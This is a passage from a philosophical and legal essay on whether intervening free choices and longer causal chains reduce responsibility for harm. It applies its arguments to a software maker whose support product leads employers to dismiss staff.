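Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, defended the intuition behind the doctrine. In a passage quoted in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016), he called it "an ingrained view of the world" that how a result comes about is central to blame. People do not see recklessness about what nature might do as comparable to recklessness about what another person might do. Kadish also thought the structure of criminal law depended on this view. Because one person cannot strictly cause another's voluntary act, the law needs separate rules on complicity to punish those who help or encourage criminals. But he admitted that the source of the view was "a bit mysterious". An intuition can be widespread and built into the law without being correct, so his defence mainly shows how much would have to change if people gave it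 up.

The English lawyer Glanville Williams stated the doctrine more absolutely in his 1989 article "Finis for Novus Actus?" Under what he called the autonomy doctrine, only the last person to exercise free choice, together with any accomplices, is responsible for the result. Williams accepted that human behaviour has causes and that judges could consider them when passing sentence, but he insisted that courts should not count them when deciding who is responsible. The House of Lords relied on his article and on Hart and Honoré's book in *Kennedy (no 2)*, in which a drug user died after injecting himself with a drug the defendant had supplied. The judges held that a supplier does not cause an informed adult of sound mind to inject himself.

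Du Bois-Pedain finds that English courts often reach results this doctrine cannot explain. In *Blaue*, the defendant stabbed a woman, who then refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. The court still held the defendant responsible for her death, although her refusal was considered and informed. When a suspect uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots the hostage, the shot can be voluntary, and careless enough for a civil court to award damages against the police, without breaking the causal chain back to the suspect. In *Kennedy (no 2)*, the judges used an addict craving his next dose as their model of a person who acts freely.

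Her most useful example for a maker is *Wallace*, because the last act in that case was lawful. A woman poured acid over her sleeping former lover, wanting to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would be with him. He spent six months in an induced coma and woke to constant pain. Once doctors had ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, his home country, where it is legal under certain conditions. Doctors there confirmed that he was of sound mind and gave him a lethal injection. The trial judge ruled that the euthanasia broke the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the murder charge to the jury to decide whether, at the time of the attack, it was reasonably foreseeable that he would take his own life because of his injuries. The jury acquitted her of murder but convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

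Neither the victim's decision nor the doctors' could have been much more deliberate or better informed. Du Bois-Pedain argues that the causal chain still held, drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, an early critic of Hart and Honoré. Feinberg thought that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, the less it disturbs the connection between an earlier act and a harm, whether or not the behaviour is voluntary. He also compared influencing someone to pulling a trigger. If a slight pull is enough, the explanation for the resulting act lies mostly in the person who was influenced, but if it takes a very strong pull, the act belongs partly to whoever pulled. The acid attack was about as strong a pull as anyone could imagine, since the victim had clung to life for as long as he had any hope.

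Feinberg's two ideas can conflict when applied to the support desk. An employer eager to cut staff is the most predictable customer, so its decision to dismiss them does little to weaken the maker's causal connection to the harm. But such an employer also needs little encouragement, so its own eagerness is most of the explanation for the dismissals. Du Bois-Pedain resolves this kind of conflict by considering what the first actor was trying to do. Someone who knowingly exploits another person's inclinations cannot excuse himself by saying that the person needed little encouragement.

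She makes the same point about *Field*. The defendant, who expected to inherit from his victim, secretly drugged him for months to make him doubt his sanity, then encouraged him to drink himself to death. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, reasoning that the victim's choice to drink was uninformed because he did not know the defendant wanted to kill him. But the victim did know he was drinking whisky. Du Bois-Pedain thinks it would have been more honest to say that the defendant's intention and long campaign of manipulation tied him to the death. On her approach, a court weighs several matters of degree, and an employer's free decision is only one of them.

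### Blomberg's symmetry argument

Blomberg (2023) argues in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* that the autonomy doctrine is wrong about blame, which is a separate question from whether it is poor law. He compares two stories with characters loosely based on the television series *The Wire*.

In the first, Lone Killer, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He aims a handgun at Mouzone, knowing that a shot has a 0.8 chance of killing him, and shoots him dead. In the second, Testimony, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the beloved of a robber named Omar, who believes the death was an accident. Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar the truth, knowing there is a 0.8 chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar feels a desire for revenge that he could resist, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead.

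Blomberg knows of no legal system in which Stringer would be liable for what he does in Testimony. He nevertheless holds that Stringer is just as much to blame for the killing as he is in Lone Killer, for these reasons:

1. In each story Stringer is responsible for a movement of his own body, bending a finger in one and moving his lips and tongue in the other. He moves freely, understands what he is doing and its moral significance, is capable of moral feelings such as guilt, and acts on desires that are his own.
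2. Someone who is responsible for an act is also responsible for its outcome if the act caused the outcome in roughly the way he intended and foresaw.
3. Blame extends from act to outcome in the same way, when a person is to blame for the act because he intended and foresaw that outcome.
4. Stringer is to blame for both movements, since each was wrong and showed his ill will towards Mouzone, and each caused Mouzone's death in roughly the way he intended and foresaw.
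5. Stringer is therefore responsible and fully to blame for the killing in both stories.

Blomberg uses "fully" to mean without excuse and in proportion to the evil that Stringer intended and foresaw. He does not mean "solely", because Omar is also fully to blame.

The argument rests mainly on the two principles that extend responsibility and blame to outcomes. Once Stringer has pulled the trigger, he no longer controls the bullet, and a passing bird could stop it. People who blame him for the death, and not just for bending a finger, accept that a person can be to blame for an outcome that depends on events outside their control. Blomberg treats Omar's decision as another such event. Some philosophers reject these principles because they think nobody is to blame for matters of luck. But they would also have to say that Stringer is not to blame for Mouzone's death in Lone Killer, so their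 objection does not distinguish the two stories.

### Objections about control and legal policy

One objection is that nobody can cause another person's free act, so Stringer's words did not cause Omar's act. Blomberg finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary life. Someone who asks a stranger for directions causes the stranger to answer, even though the stranger could have refused.

A subtler objection is that Stringer has less control in Testimony because Omar, unlike a gun, might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Marius Usher think that agents must bring about results robustly, so that the results would still follow if circumstances were slightly different. Blomberg replies that a free person can be a very reliable link. Omar may be so committed to revenge that nothing would deter him, and people in a chain of command usually do as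 their superiors tell them. A fragile causal chain does not excuse anyone either. A serial killer who used elaborate contraptions, any part of which could easily fail, would still be to blame for his victims' deaths.

Blomberg concludes that responsibility depends on whether Stringer could intend and foresee the path to the death, citing Michael Zimmerman's 1985 article "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility." He also cites Zimmerman against what he calls the "pie model" of blame, on which each wrong carries a fixed amount of blame, so more for Omar means less for Stringer. If two people can each be fully to blame for one killing, then the employer's responsibility for a dismissal is no evidence that the maker is not responsible.

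Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, offers a different reason for distinguishing Stringer from Omar. He accepts that someone who contributes to another person's act also contributes to its results, but he denies that the two contributions must be of the same kind. In his view, people answer directly for their own acts and indirectly for other people's, to the extent that their own acts contribute to them. Gardner thinks this difference follows from what it is to act for reasons, and his argument does not require free choices to be uncaused. His opponent, Moore, holds that causal contributions differ only in degree. If Gardner is right, Stringer and Omar may have committed different wrongs that led to the same death. But a different wrong is not necessarily a lesser one, so Blomberg could accept much of this and still blame Stringer fully.

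One objection is that courts have good policy reasons to stop at the last free actor. Blomberg answers with a third story, Deception, in which Stringer uses fabricated evidence to convince Omar that the innocent Mouzone is a murderer. An American court could convict Stringer of instigating murder, and a German court could convict him as a perpetrator alongside Omar. Yet Stringer may foresee the killing equally well whether he lies to Omar or tells him the truth. Blomberg allows that courts might sensibly treat the cases differently, because a judge cannot see into Stringer's mind and a lie is good evidence of malice. That would justify the autonomy doctrine as a rule for courts with limited evidence, but not as an account of who is to blame.

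The symmetry argument seems sound for people like Stringer, who set out to use someone else's free choice to do harm. It applies only partly to makers. A maker who sells a helpful tool may foresee that some buyers will dismiss staff, but not want them to. Blomberg thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing can also be to blame for it, though not fully. In either case, there must be something wrong with the first person's act, and in both of Stringer's stories his malice makes it wrong.

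### How the later actor can wrong the earlier one

Bazargan-Forward concludes that the second person's choice makes that person's own conduct worse, whereas most writers ask whether it makes the first person's conduct less bad.

He compares two cases. In Bulldozer 1, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In Bulldozer 2, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake on a night when gales are forecast, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into someone's property. In both cases something outside the worker's control turns his carelessness into damage. But the vandal, unlike the wind, has wronged the worker. The vandal makes the worker answerable for the damage, so the property's owners may demand compensation from the worker if the vandal escapes. The vandal has also used the worker's mistake for a wrongful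 purpose that the worker rejects.

The worker can tell the vandal, "your actions made me a contributor to the theft", but the vandal cannot reply that the worker made him steal, because the worker gave him only an opportunity. The vandal therefore wrongs both the owners and the worker. This is a reason, other things being equal, to hold the later actor more accountable without excusing the earlier one. This reason is distinct from the simpler point that the later actor usually runs a greater risk of doing harm, because the earlier actor's risk depends on two uncertain steps.

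One difficulty is that the earlier actor may never have to pay anything. Bazargan-Forward imagines a gun seller whose customer kills a bystander with no estate and no friends to compensate. He argues that the customer has still wronged the seller, because others would now be entitled to make the seller pay if there were anyone to compensate.

In a harder case, a man gets rid of his gun collection by throwing the guns from his car in a high-crime neighbourhood, and a criminal picks one up and commits a murder with it. It seems odd to count the man among the murderer's victims. Bazargan-Forward says that the murderer did wrong the man, but that the man would be hypocritical to complain. This preserves the principle, although a wrong that its victim has no standing to complain about adds little to the wrong of the murder itself.

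In the support desk case, the principle would apply if the buyer used the software wrongfully, such as using it as a pretext to dismiss staff who had complained about safety. A maker that opposed this could fairly say that the buyer had made it a party to a wrong. Only a maker that rejects what the buyer did can make this complaint, so one that had recommended the dismissals could hardly do so.

### Enabling and motivating

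A first actor can enable someone else's act by supplying the means, as the construction worker did when he left the keys in the bulldozer. Or he can motivate it by supplying a reason, as Stringer did when he told Omar about the murder. Bazargan-Forward suspects that the difference affects how we should judge both people, but he leaves the question open.

Legal writers generally treat motivating someone to do harm as a closer connection to the harm than supplying the opportunity. On Moore's list, a later act supersedes an earlier one only if the later actor's motive is independent of the first actor. Hart and Honoré likewise hold that someone who persuades or bribes another to act remains connected to the result, while someone who merely supplies an opportunity usually does not, unless people commonly exploit it. But they thought it reasonable to say that an instigator "caused" another person's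 crime only if the instigator used threats, lies or authority, and that one who used other means "induced" it.

This ranking makes some sense, because a person who supplies a reason takes part in the decision, which is then not wholly independent of him. But the harm can depend on the means even when the reason was unnecessary. An employer that already wanted to reduce its wage bill hardly needs a salesman to point out the savings, but without the software it might have had to keep all 100 staff. On Blomberg's principles the distinction should not matter in itself, because someone who hands over a gun intending a murder can foresee and intend the death just as much as someone who talks the murderer into it.

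The two are also hard to separate in business. A maker who offers to handle routine complaints for a tenth of what the staff cost gives the buyer the means to do without them, and the price is a reason to do so even if the maker never mentions jobs. A maker who pitches the product as labour-saving makes that reason explicit, and may suggest it to managers who had been thinking only about quicker answers.

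In nearly all of these examples the second person does something wrong. Omar commits murder, and the vandal steals a bulldozer. The philosophers ask whether the first person shares the blame for that wrong. Bazargan-Forward limits his argument to wrongful second acts and leaves morally commendable ones for another time. In *Wallace* the Belgian doctors acted lawfully, but the woman who threw the acid had committed a terrible crime. But if a maker honestly sells working software and an employer lawfully dismisses the staff it no longer needs, there may be no wrongdoing by either of them, and so no blame to share.

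## Whether a longer chain means less responsibility

An actor seems less responsible for a harm the more that happens between the act and the harm. A maker of support software can appeal to this idea even if the buyer's free choice does not relieve it of responsibility, because a purchase, a staffing decision and a dismissal all come between its work and the worker's lost wages. But it is unclear whether the length of a chain depends on distance, time, the number of events, the number of people who had to choose, or how unlikely the harm was when the first actor acted.

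### Distance, time and the number of links

Physical distance is the easiest factor to rule out. In the Californian case *People v. Botkin* (1901), the defendant posted poisoned sweets across the continent, and few people would think her guiltier if the victim had lived next door. Time can be ruled out too, since someone who buries a bomb is still responsible if it explodes years later.

Moore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives both examples as standard criticisms of the view that causes weaken with distance. Cardozo had answered such criticism in a case before *Palsgraf*, saying that the community plainly does feel that distance matters. Moore hopes for a better answer, and suggests that distance and time are rough proxies for the number of events through which a cause works. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may be a but-for cause of someone's reading an encyclopedia entry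 today, but so many other events have contributed since that Caesar's share has petered out.

Events have no natural unit, so a causal chain has no fixed number of links. Abrams points out that anyone who draws a chain can always add links to it. If responsibility fell with every link, the maker's share would depend on how finely someone chose to divide the events. "He torched the house and it burned" has two links, and mentioning the match adds a third. One could likewise divide the buyer's staffing decision into a spreadsheet, a meeting, a vote and an email to the personnel department, or shorten the whole chain to "the maker sold the software and the worker lost a job".

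Adding links to the chain does not change the order of the causes, however. In Abrams's comparison, a road runs through Philadelphia, New York and Boston, and New York is closer to Boston than Philadelphia is, no matter how many other towns are drawn on the map. Likewise, the buyer remains a closer cause of the harm than the maker, but we can't tell from the order how much closer, or whether the difference should matter.

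Counting only human choices gives a causal chain fewer and clearer links. But whether a choice relieves an earlier actor of responsibility depends on how free, informed and wrongful it was, and even many innocent choices may not reduce that responsibility. Someone who mails poisoned candy is still responsible for the poisoning, although postal workers chose to deliver the candy and the victim chose to eat it.

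### Whether causation comes in degrees

Moore's suggestion depends on the idea that one thing can be more of a cause than another. On this view, causation "tires" along a chain until too little is left for responsibility. Some legal doctrines seem to depend on the same idea. American courts may consider the strength of the causal connection when they divide damages among several defendants, and in 1911 the scholar Jeremiah Smith proposed holding people liable only if they were a "substantial factor" in the harm.

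Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, defends the claim that causation comes in degrees but does not commit to Moore's account of how it fades along the chain. He notes that even on Moore's account, a distant cause that starts out enormously strong can outweigh a weak cause close to the effect, so a long chain would not guarantee a small contribution.

One objection to the idea that causation comes in degrees is that most theories treat it as all or nothing. Demirtas replies that a belief either is or is not justified, yet some beliefs are more justified than others. The main theories also leave room for degrees. If causing something means transferring energy to it, one cause can transfer more energy than another. If it means raising the probability of an effect, one cause can raise it more than another.

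Another objection concerns causes that are each necessary but not sufficient on their own. If it takes all ten teenagers in a group to push a boulder down a hill, it seems arbitrary to call one of them more of a cause than the rest. Demirtas answers with a tank that needs ten gallons of water. If one person pours in seven gallons and another pours in three, the first surely contributed more, although the tank needed both. This works well for water, which can be measured in gallons, but it is harder to apply to a dismissal, because there is no similar way to measure how much the maker and the buyer each contributed.

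The philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues in *More of a Cause?* (2019) that degrees of causal contribution are an illusion. She starts from two plausible measures, how close a cause comes to being sufficient for the effect and how close it comes to being necessary. Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees* illustrates the conflict between them with a dish made mostly of black beans, which the cook could have replaced, and a little cilantro, which the cook could not. It is hard to say which ingredient contributed more overall, and Sartorio concludes that the question has no answer.

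Demirtas thinks this argument is too quick. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which acts are right, yet hardly anyone concludes that rightness is an illusion. The reply is fair, but it leaves open which measure to use. Suppose the buyer would have kept all 100 support staff without the software. The sale and the staffing decision were then equally necessary for the dismissals, but the staffing decision came much closer to being sufficient, since many firms buy such software and dismiss nobody. The buyer therefore contributed more than the seller if we measure by sufficiency, but the same amount if we measure by necessity.

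### When causation does not carry along a chain

People who trace a harm back through several steps usually assume that causation is transitive, meaning that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first also causes the third. Sartorio (2003), in *The Causal and the Moral*, uses a railway case to show why many philosophers doubt this. A runaway train is heading for a man stuck on the track. Someone flips a switch that sends the train onto a side track, but the two tracks rejoin before they reach the man, and the train kills him. The flip caused the train to run on the side track, and its running there led to his death. Yet the flip does not seem to have caused the death, because it affected only the route.

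Sartorio tests whether people deny the causal link only because they do not blame the person at the switch. She replaces the person with a gust of wind and the victim with an apple, and it still seems wrong to say that the flip caused the apple to be squashed. She argues that a cause must contribute more to its effect than its absence would have. Flipping the switch and leaving it alone contribute equally to the death, so neither causes it. She contrasts this with an assassin who shoots a victim while a backup gunman waits. The assassin's shot clearly killed the victim, even though he would have died anyway.

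Something similar could happen at the support desk. If a buyer has already decided which 40 people to dismiss and when, a salesman's only effect might be to persuade it to make the cuts as part of an AI programme instead of a general reorganisation. The sale led to the AI programme and the programme led to the dismissals but, like the flip of the switch, the sale does not seem to have caused the final outcome. The railway case does not support Moore's idea that causation weakens as a chain gets longer, because causation fails there after only two steps and may still carry along a much longer chain.

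### Whether blame follows contribution

Even if causation weakens along a chain, blame may not weaken with it. Demirtas rejects the principle that, other things being equal, people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they contributed to it. He tries six ways of measuring contribution and finds a counterexample to each, comparing people with the same intentions and knowledge.

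| Measure of contribution | Case | Who would be more to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Energy transferred | One murder takes 10 units of energy and another takes 20 | The murderer who used 20 |
| Share of the energy needed | Two people push a man off a cliff edge, one of them twice as hard | The one who pushed harder |
| Portion of the outcome that depends on the act | Two friends prepare equally good material for a defamatory video and happen to use more of one friend's | The friend whose material they used more |
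| Difficulty of replacing the person | Two criminals plan kidnappings, one of a well-guarded victim that nobody else in the gang could have planned | The planner with the rare skill |
| Influence on when and how the harm happens | Two people press buttons that kill only in combination, and one button also affects the timing and method | The person at that button |
| Increase in the probability of harm | A man kills one victim with a poison that works 65 per cent of the time and another with one that works 95 per cent of the time | The same man, but more for the second killing |

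None of these conclusions is attractive. The first measure would even make smothering a child less blameworthy than smothering an adult, because it takes less force.

Cases like the following make the principle seem plausible. Suzy bakes a birthday cake, and Billy adds a couple of cherries. Suzy deserves more praise, seemingly because she did more, but Demirtas thinks it is because she cared more. If Billy had worked just as hard, but a demon had kept undoing all his work except the cherries, he would deserve as much praise as Suzy.

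Demirtas is persuasive about people who set out to do harm, but all six of his cases involve such people, so the cases do not show that contribution is irrelevant when someone is merely careless. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein treats the amount a person contributes as one factor in responsibility, but she finds that existing theories of causation miss the differences in contribution that matter morally. She also points out that the size of one person's share can depend on what other people do, which she calls "proportionality luck".

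Demirtas goes further and argues that blame depends only on what is internal to people, such as their beliefs, motives and control over their decisions, and not on consequences. On this view a long chain does not by itself reduce blame, though it may affect what the first actor knew or expected. He concludes that nobody is to blame for what an AI system does, since that is at most a consequence of someone's choices, but he thinks people may still owe compensation for it.

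How much someone contributed seems more relevant to compensation. If two factories pollute a river, it is reasonable to consider how much each released when dividing the cost of the clean-up. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, argues that legal liability should match the degree of a person's contribution. In his view, several events cause a harm together and some contribute more than others, although causing itself does not come in degrees. A maker could therefore be fully to blame for its own conduct and still owe a displaced worker only a small part of the compensation.

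### Responsibility without causing the harm

Sartorio also challenges the assumption that people must cause an outcome to be responsible for it. A chemical leak at a plant is about to cause an explosion. The only way to prevent it is to press two buttons, in different rooms, at the same moment. Two employees each have charge of one button and cannot contact each other. Each decides to go on reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. Her argument is as follows:

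1. Each employee is responsible for the explosion. Otherwise each would escape responsibility only because the other had also behaved badly.
2. Suppose that a machine controls the second button and jams. The one remaining employee's failure to press the first button does not then cause the explosion, because pressing it would have achieved nothing.
3. Whether a person or a machine left the second button unpressed makes no difference to what the failure to press the first one caused.
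4. Neither employee's failure therefore caused the explosion in the original case, although both employees are responsible for it.

On Sartorio's account, the two employees' joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion. Responsibility for that failure extends to the explosion because the one caused the other, but neither employee's responsibility for the joint failure comes from having caused it.

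The second step is probably the weakest. Under the NESS test, not pressing the first button was enough to let the explosion happen, so it counts as a cause even when the other button jams. Sartorio replies that this test counts far too many things as causes. A person who stays on the beach while a child drowns would be a cause of the death even if sharks in the water would have made rescue impossible.

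If Sartorio is right, the length of a causal chain cannot determine responsibility, because someone can be responsible for a harm even if no causal chain connects their own act or omission to it. Suppose a retraining fund will open only if both the maker and the buyer pay into it, and neither pays. Each can truthfully tell the worker that its own payment would have made no difference, but on Sartorio's view this excuses neither, provided both ought to have paid.

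### Length as probability

Probability is a more promising way to understand length. Suppose an act has a 0.3 chance of leading to a second act, which has a 0.2 chance of causing harm, and the first act can do harm only through the second. The first act then carries a 0.06 risk of harm (0.3 × 0.2), and the second a 0.2 risk. In Bazargan-Forward's general version, the two steps have chances *n*₁ and *n*₂, and the earlier actor imposes a risk of *n*₁ × *n*₂, which is smaller than *n*₂ whenever the first step is uncertain.

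Unlike a count of links, this measure of length doesn't depend on how finely the steps are divided. If someone divides the first step into two smaller ones with chances of 0.6 and 0.5, their product is still 0.3 and the risk is still 0.06. A chain with more steps can also be riskier than one with fewer. A chain of five steps, each with a 0.9 chance of leading to the next, ends in harm about 59 per cent of the time, nearly ten times as often as the two-step chain.

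Suppose that after the sale there is a 0.5 chance that the buyer will dismiss 40 of the 100 staff at its support desk. If all 100 are equally likely to be dismissed, each worker's risk is 0.2. If that risk would have been 0.05 without the software, the sale added 0.15.

A maker also sells to many customers. If each sale carries a 6 per cent risk of some harm, 100 independent sales will lead to six harms on average, and the chance of at least one is more than 99 per cent. The maker can therefore be almost certain that someone will be harmed, even though the chain from any one sale to harm is unlikely.

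The earlier actor does not always run the smaller risk. A version of Bazargan-Forward's bulldozer case illustrates his counterexample. An employee leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. There is a 95 per cent chance that a reckless thief will take it, and such a thief has a 95 per cent chance of doing damage. There is a 5 per cent chance that a skilful thief will take it, and such a thief has a 5 per cent chance of doing damage. The risk of damage through the reckless thief is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent. The risk through the skilful thief is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, which the paper misprints as 0.0025 per cent.

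Suppose the skilful thief takes the bulldozer and wrecks a fence. His act was closer to the damage than the employee's, but it carried only a 5 per cent risk of causing damage, compared with 90.5 per cent for the employee's. If the thief still seems to have behaved worse, the reason cannot be that he took the greater risk.

Probability is a better guide to blame when someone risks harm than when someone intends it. A driver who takes a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone may have done nothing wrong, but choosing the weaker of two poisons does not excuse a murderer whose victim dies.

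### Tracing back until someone absorbs responsibility

Courts sometimes talk as though a causal chain can become too long. In 1989 a pump caught fire at a Texaco plant in Port Arthur, Texas. About two hours later, when the fire was out, an employee, Sue Allbritton, went with her supervisor to see to a valve. They took a shortcut over a pipe rack instead of the usual, safer route. On the way back she slipped because the ground was still wet from the firefighting. She sued the pump's manufacturer. According to Abrams, the Texas Supreme Court found the pump "too remotely connected" with her injury. It suggested that the manufacturer's liability might have ended when the crisis was over or when the two left their usual route.

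The court's two stopping points illustrate Abrams's complaint about this approach. He thinks it is impossible to determine, on causal grounds alone, how far forward responsibility runs before it becomes too remote. His own method of tracing back from the injury needs rules for when someone absorbs the responsibility, and he proposes roughly these:

- Someone who intended the harm absorbs all of it, and the tracing stops.
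- Someone who was careless may absorb only part of it, and the rest may pass further back.
- Someone who was not at fault normally absorbs none of it, and the tracing continues.
- Someone who was justified in causing the harm may defeat the claim altogether.

In the squib case, tracing the harm back leads past Ryal and Willis and stops at Shepherd, who threw the firework first. On this account, even ten innocent intermediaries would not protect the first wrongdoer from responsibility, but one intermediary who acted deliberately might protect everyone earlier in the chain.

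A lawful dismissal by an employer that bought the software is hard to classify. If the employer merely acted without fault, we trace responsibility back to the software's maker. If the employer was justified, the claim may end there. The worker would probably get nothing in either case, because an honest maker of working software is not at fault either.

Abrams also allows that when the nearer wrongdoer is liable but has no money, an earlier one may sometimes have to pay as a kind of guarantor, with a right to recover the money if the nearer one can ever pay. His account is convincing about compensation, since a victim can recover the full loss only once. It is less helpful about blame. If two people can each be fully to blame for one killing, as Blomberg argues, blaming the nearer one does not reduce the other's blame.

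### The Catholic doctrine of cooperation

In the Catholic moral doctrine of cooperation, someone who helps a wrongdoer and shares the wrongdoer's aim cooperates formally, which is wrong however small or distant the help. Someone who helps without sharing the aim cooperates materially. Taking part in the wrongful act is then harder to justify than supplying something beforehand, and the closer the help is to the act, the weightier the reason for giving it must be. A locksmith who teaches a pupil to pick locks in the hope that the pupil will burgle a house cooperates formally. A bus driver who takes the burglar to the right street cooperates materially and remotely, and is justified by the need to run a bus service.

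Barrera (2011), in *Who is morally responsible in the chain of causation?*, applies the doctrine to markets, where the division of labour connects almost everyone to distant harms. He quotes the philosopher David Oderberg's warning that morality must permit some bad effects or it will "reduce people to virtual inaction". Barrera looks to tort law for methods of deciding where moral complicity ends. Hart and Honoré, however, thought that tort law had taken its own limits from the way ordinary people talk about causes.

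Under this doctrine, a maker who wants its customers to dismiss workers is judged differently from one who only expects some of them to, no matter how many steps separate either maker from the workers. But the doctrine applies only to helping with wrongdoing, so neither maker is at fault under it unless the dismissals are wrong.

### What length can stand in for

The length of a causal chain is still useful evidence when little else is known. Events could usually have gone differently at each extra step, so a long chain often means the harm was unlikely, hard to foresee and largely outside the first actor's control. These are better reasons for reducing someone's responsibility than length itself, so it makes sense to check them directly where possible. For a software maker, that means finding out how many earlier customers cut staff and what the maker knew about it.

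The length of a causal chain is most misleading as a guide to responsibility when its links are dependable. Suppose one maker sells its support software directly, while another sells an identical product through a distributor and a consultancy, each of which passes on 98 per cent of the orders. The second chain has two more links, but about 96 per cent of the orders still reach a buyer, so the workers are hardly any safer. If every link reduced responsibility, the first maker could reduce its own just by hiring a distributor. Bacon's exception for fraud guards against the same way of avoiding responsibility.

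## What experiments show about blame along a causal chain

Judges often appeal to common sense when they decide whether a cause is too remote. Lord Wright wrote in 1942 that courts should understand causation as "the man in the street" does, and not as a scientist or metaphysician would. Summers (2018) reports in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that the House of Lords has endorsed this approach several times, although the legal scholar Jane Stapleton calls such appeals "an empty slogan". If judges mean what they say, the way ordinary people pick out causes matters to the law, and psychologists can study it by experiment. They usually give participants a short story about a harm with several contributors, then ask how much each one caused the harm and how much each is to blame.

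### Where a cause stands in the chain

*Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) studied sequences of events that end badly. In one story, a wife gives her sick husband an overdose of medicine and then calls an ambulance. The ambulance centre ignores the call, and he dies. The experimenters varied whether the wife and the ambulance centre acted deliberately. According to *Manipulating morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015), these participants always blamed the later contributor slightly more. They also gave higher cause and blame ratings to people who acted on purpose or could foresee the result.

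Denis Hilton and colleagues found in 2010 that people prefer to explain an outcome by a voluntary act rather than a physical event. This supports Hart and Honoré's view of the petrol and the breeze in their forest fire example.

Neele Engelmann and Michael Waldmann (2022) studied why distance from a harm matters to people. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that people consider an act more permissible in a longer chain because the harm seems less likely and the actor less able to foresee it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) adds that distance tends to stop mattering when people think the links are strong. People therefore seem to treat length much as the probability account does, as a sign that the harm was unlikely.

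### Giving the order and carrying it out

In the ambulance story, the two contributors act independently. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) studied a chain in which one person gets another to act. Ninety British participants read that Adam met Ben, gave him specific instructions for attacking Veronica, and told him to make it look like an accident. Ben attacked her and she died. Participants rated each man from 0 to 100.

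On average, participants rated Ben at 89.9 for causing the death and Adam at 75.0. The standardised difference (the gap divided by the spread in participants' answers) was 0.56, a medium-sized effect. The gaps were smaller for blame (91.0 and 83.4) and punishment (87.7 and 79.9). The two causal ratings add up to far more than 100, so participants were evidently not dividing a fixed amount of causation between the men. By contrast, criminal law in Britain and the United States generally treats someone who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the person who carries it out.

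Ben may have received higher ratings simply because he acted last. To test this, Cheung and colleagues gave 256 participants one of three stories, some with an extra step at the end. In the extended version of the original story, Veronica survives with a damaged leg and later dies in a fall caused by the injury. The extra step slightly lowered both men's ratings for cause and punishment but hardly changed their ratings for blame. The person who carried out the attack still got higher ratings than the person who ordered it. On a measure of how much each factor explained the variation in causal ratings, the men's roles scored 0.31 and the extra step 0.02. In a further experiment with 384 participants, the stories also stated what each man intended, and the extra step had no detectable effect on ratings of cause, blame or punishment.

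Intention made more difference. In one experiment, 136 participants judged a scenario in which Adam asked Ben either to kill Veronica or only to rough her up. When Adam wanted only a beating, the average causal rating was 80.3 for him and 95.4 for Ben. When he wanted her dead, the ratings were 88.9 and 91.8, which was not a statistically significant difference. Blame followed the same pattern. The events were the same in both versions, so wanting the death seems to have made Adam look like more of a cause, as well as a worse person. This finding fits well with the lawyers' maxim that no intended harm is too remote.

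These causal ratings did not simply follow the but-for test. The 384 participants rated the attacker as more of a cause than the person who ordered the attack, even though they thought the harm less likely to have happened without the person who ordered it (14.8 on a 100-point scale) than without the attacker (22.6). They also thought it fairly likely that the person who ordered the attack would have hired someone else.

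A software seller usually doesn't give orders and is more like someone who supplies the means. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* reports three experiments in which participants read short descriptions of wrongful outcomes and distinguished people who caused an outcome from people who only made it possible. They held the enablers less responsible and gave them shorter prison sentences and lower fines. They also assigned more total blame when more people were involved, which again suggests they did not think of blame as a fixed quantity.

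Some people may escape blame too easily by acting through an intermediary. Phillips and Shaw cite experiments in which participants blamed someone less for a selfish act when that person used an intermediary, even if the person knew what the intermediary would do and chose them for that reason. If the same is true of companies, a maker that hires a distributor may receive less blame.

### When someone else wanted the act

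In their own experiments, Phillips and Shaw reversed the question and tested how an earlier person's intentions affect blame for a later one. In their main story, a government destroys farm machinery and food stores, food runs short, and a group of industrial workers raids a village, stealing food and killing people. Some of the 78 American participants read that the government had planned the raid to start a war, and others that it had destroyed the food by accident. The workers faced the same shortage in both versions and had no reason to suspect a plan. Participants still blamed them less when the government had planned the raid, with average agreement that the workers should be blamed at 4.35, compared with 5.32 in the accident version, a standardised difference of 0.62.

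In an experiment with 334 participants, the government always wanted a raid on one particular village, but in some versions the workers attacked a different one. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the intended village (an average of 3.89) than when they attacked the other one (4.27). Participants blamed the government almost equally in both cases, so they do not seem to have shifted a fixed amount of blame from the workers to the government.

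Phillips and Shaw conclude that participants saw the government as controlling the workers from a distance. In their last experiment, 300 participants each read one of four similar stories. Agreement that the first party "made" the second party act averaged 5.27 when the first party had planned the act and 3.51 when it had not. Participants who instead rated how much the situation caused the act gave similar answers whether or not the first party had planned it.

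It is less certain that this causal judgment lowers the blame. The evidence is a mediation analysis, which tests statistically whether answers to one question account for an effect on answers to another. In the later experiments, participants answered the blame question before the causation question, so they may have chosen causal ratings to fit the blame they had already given.

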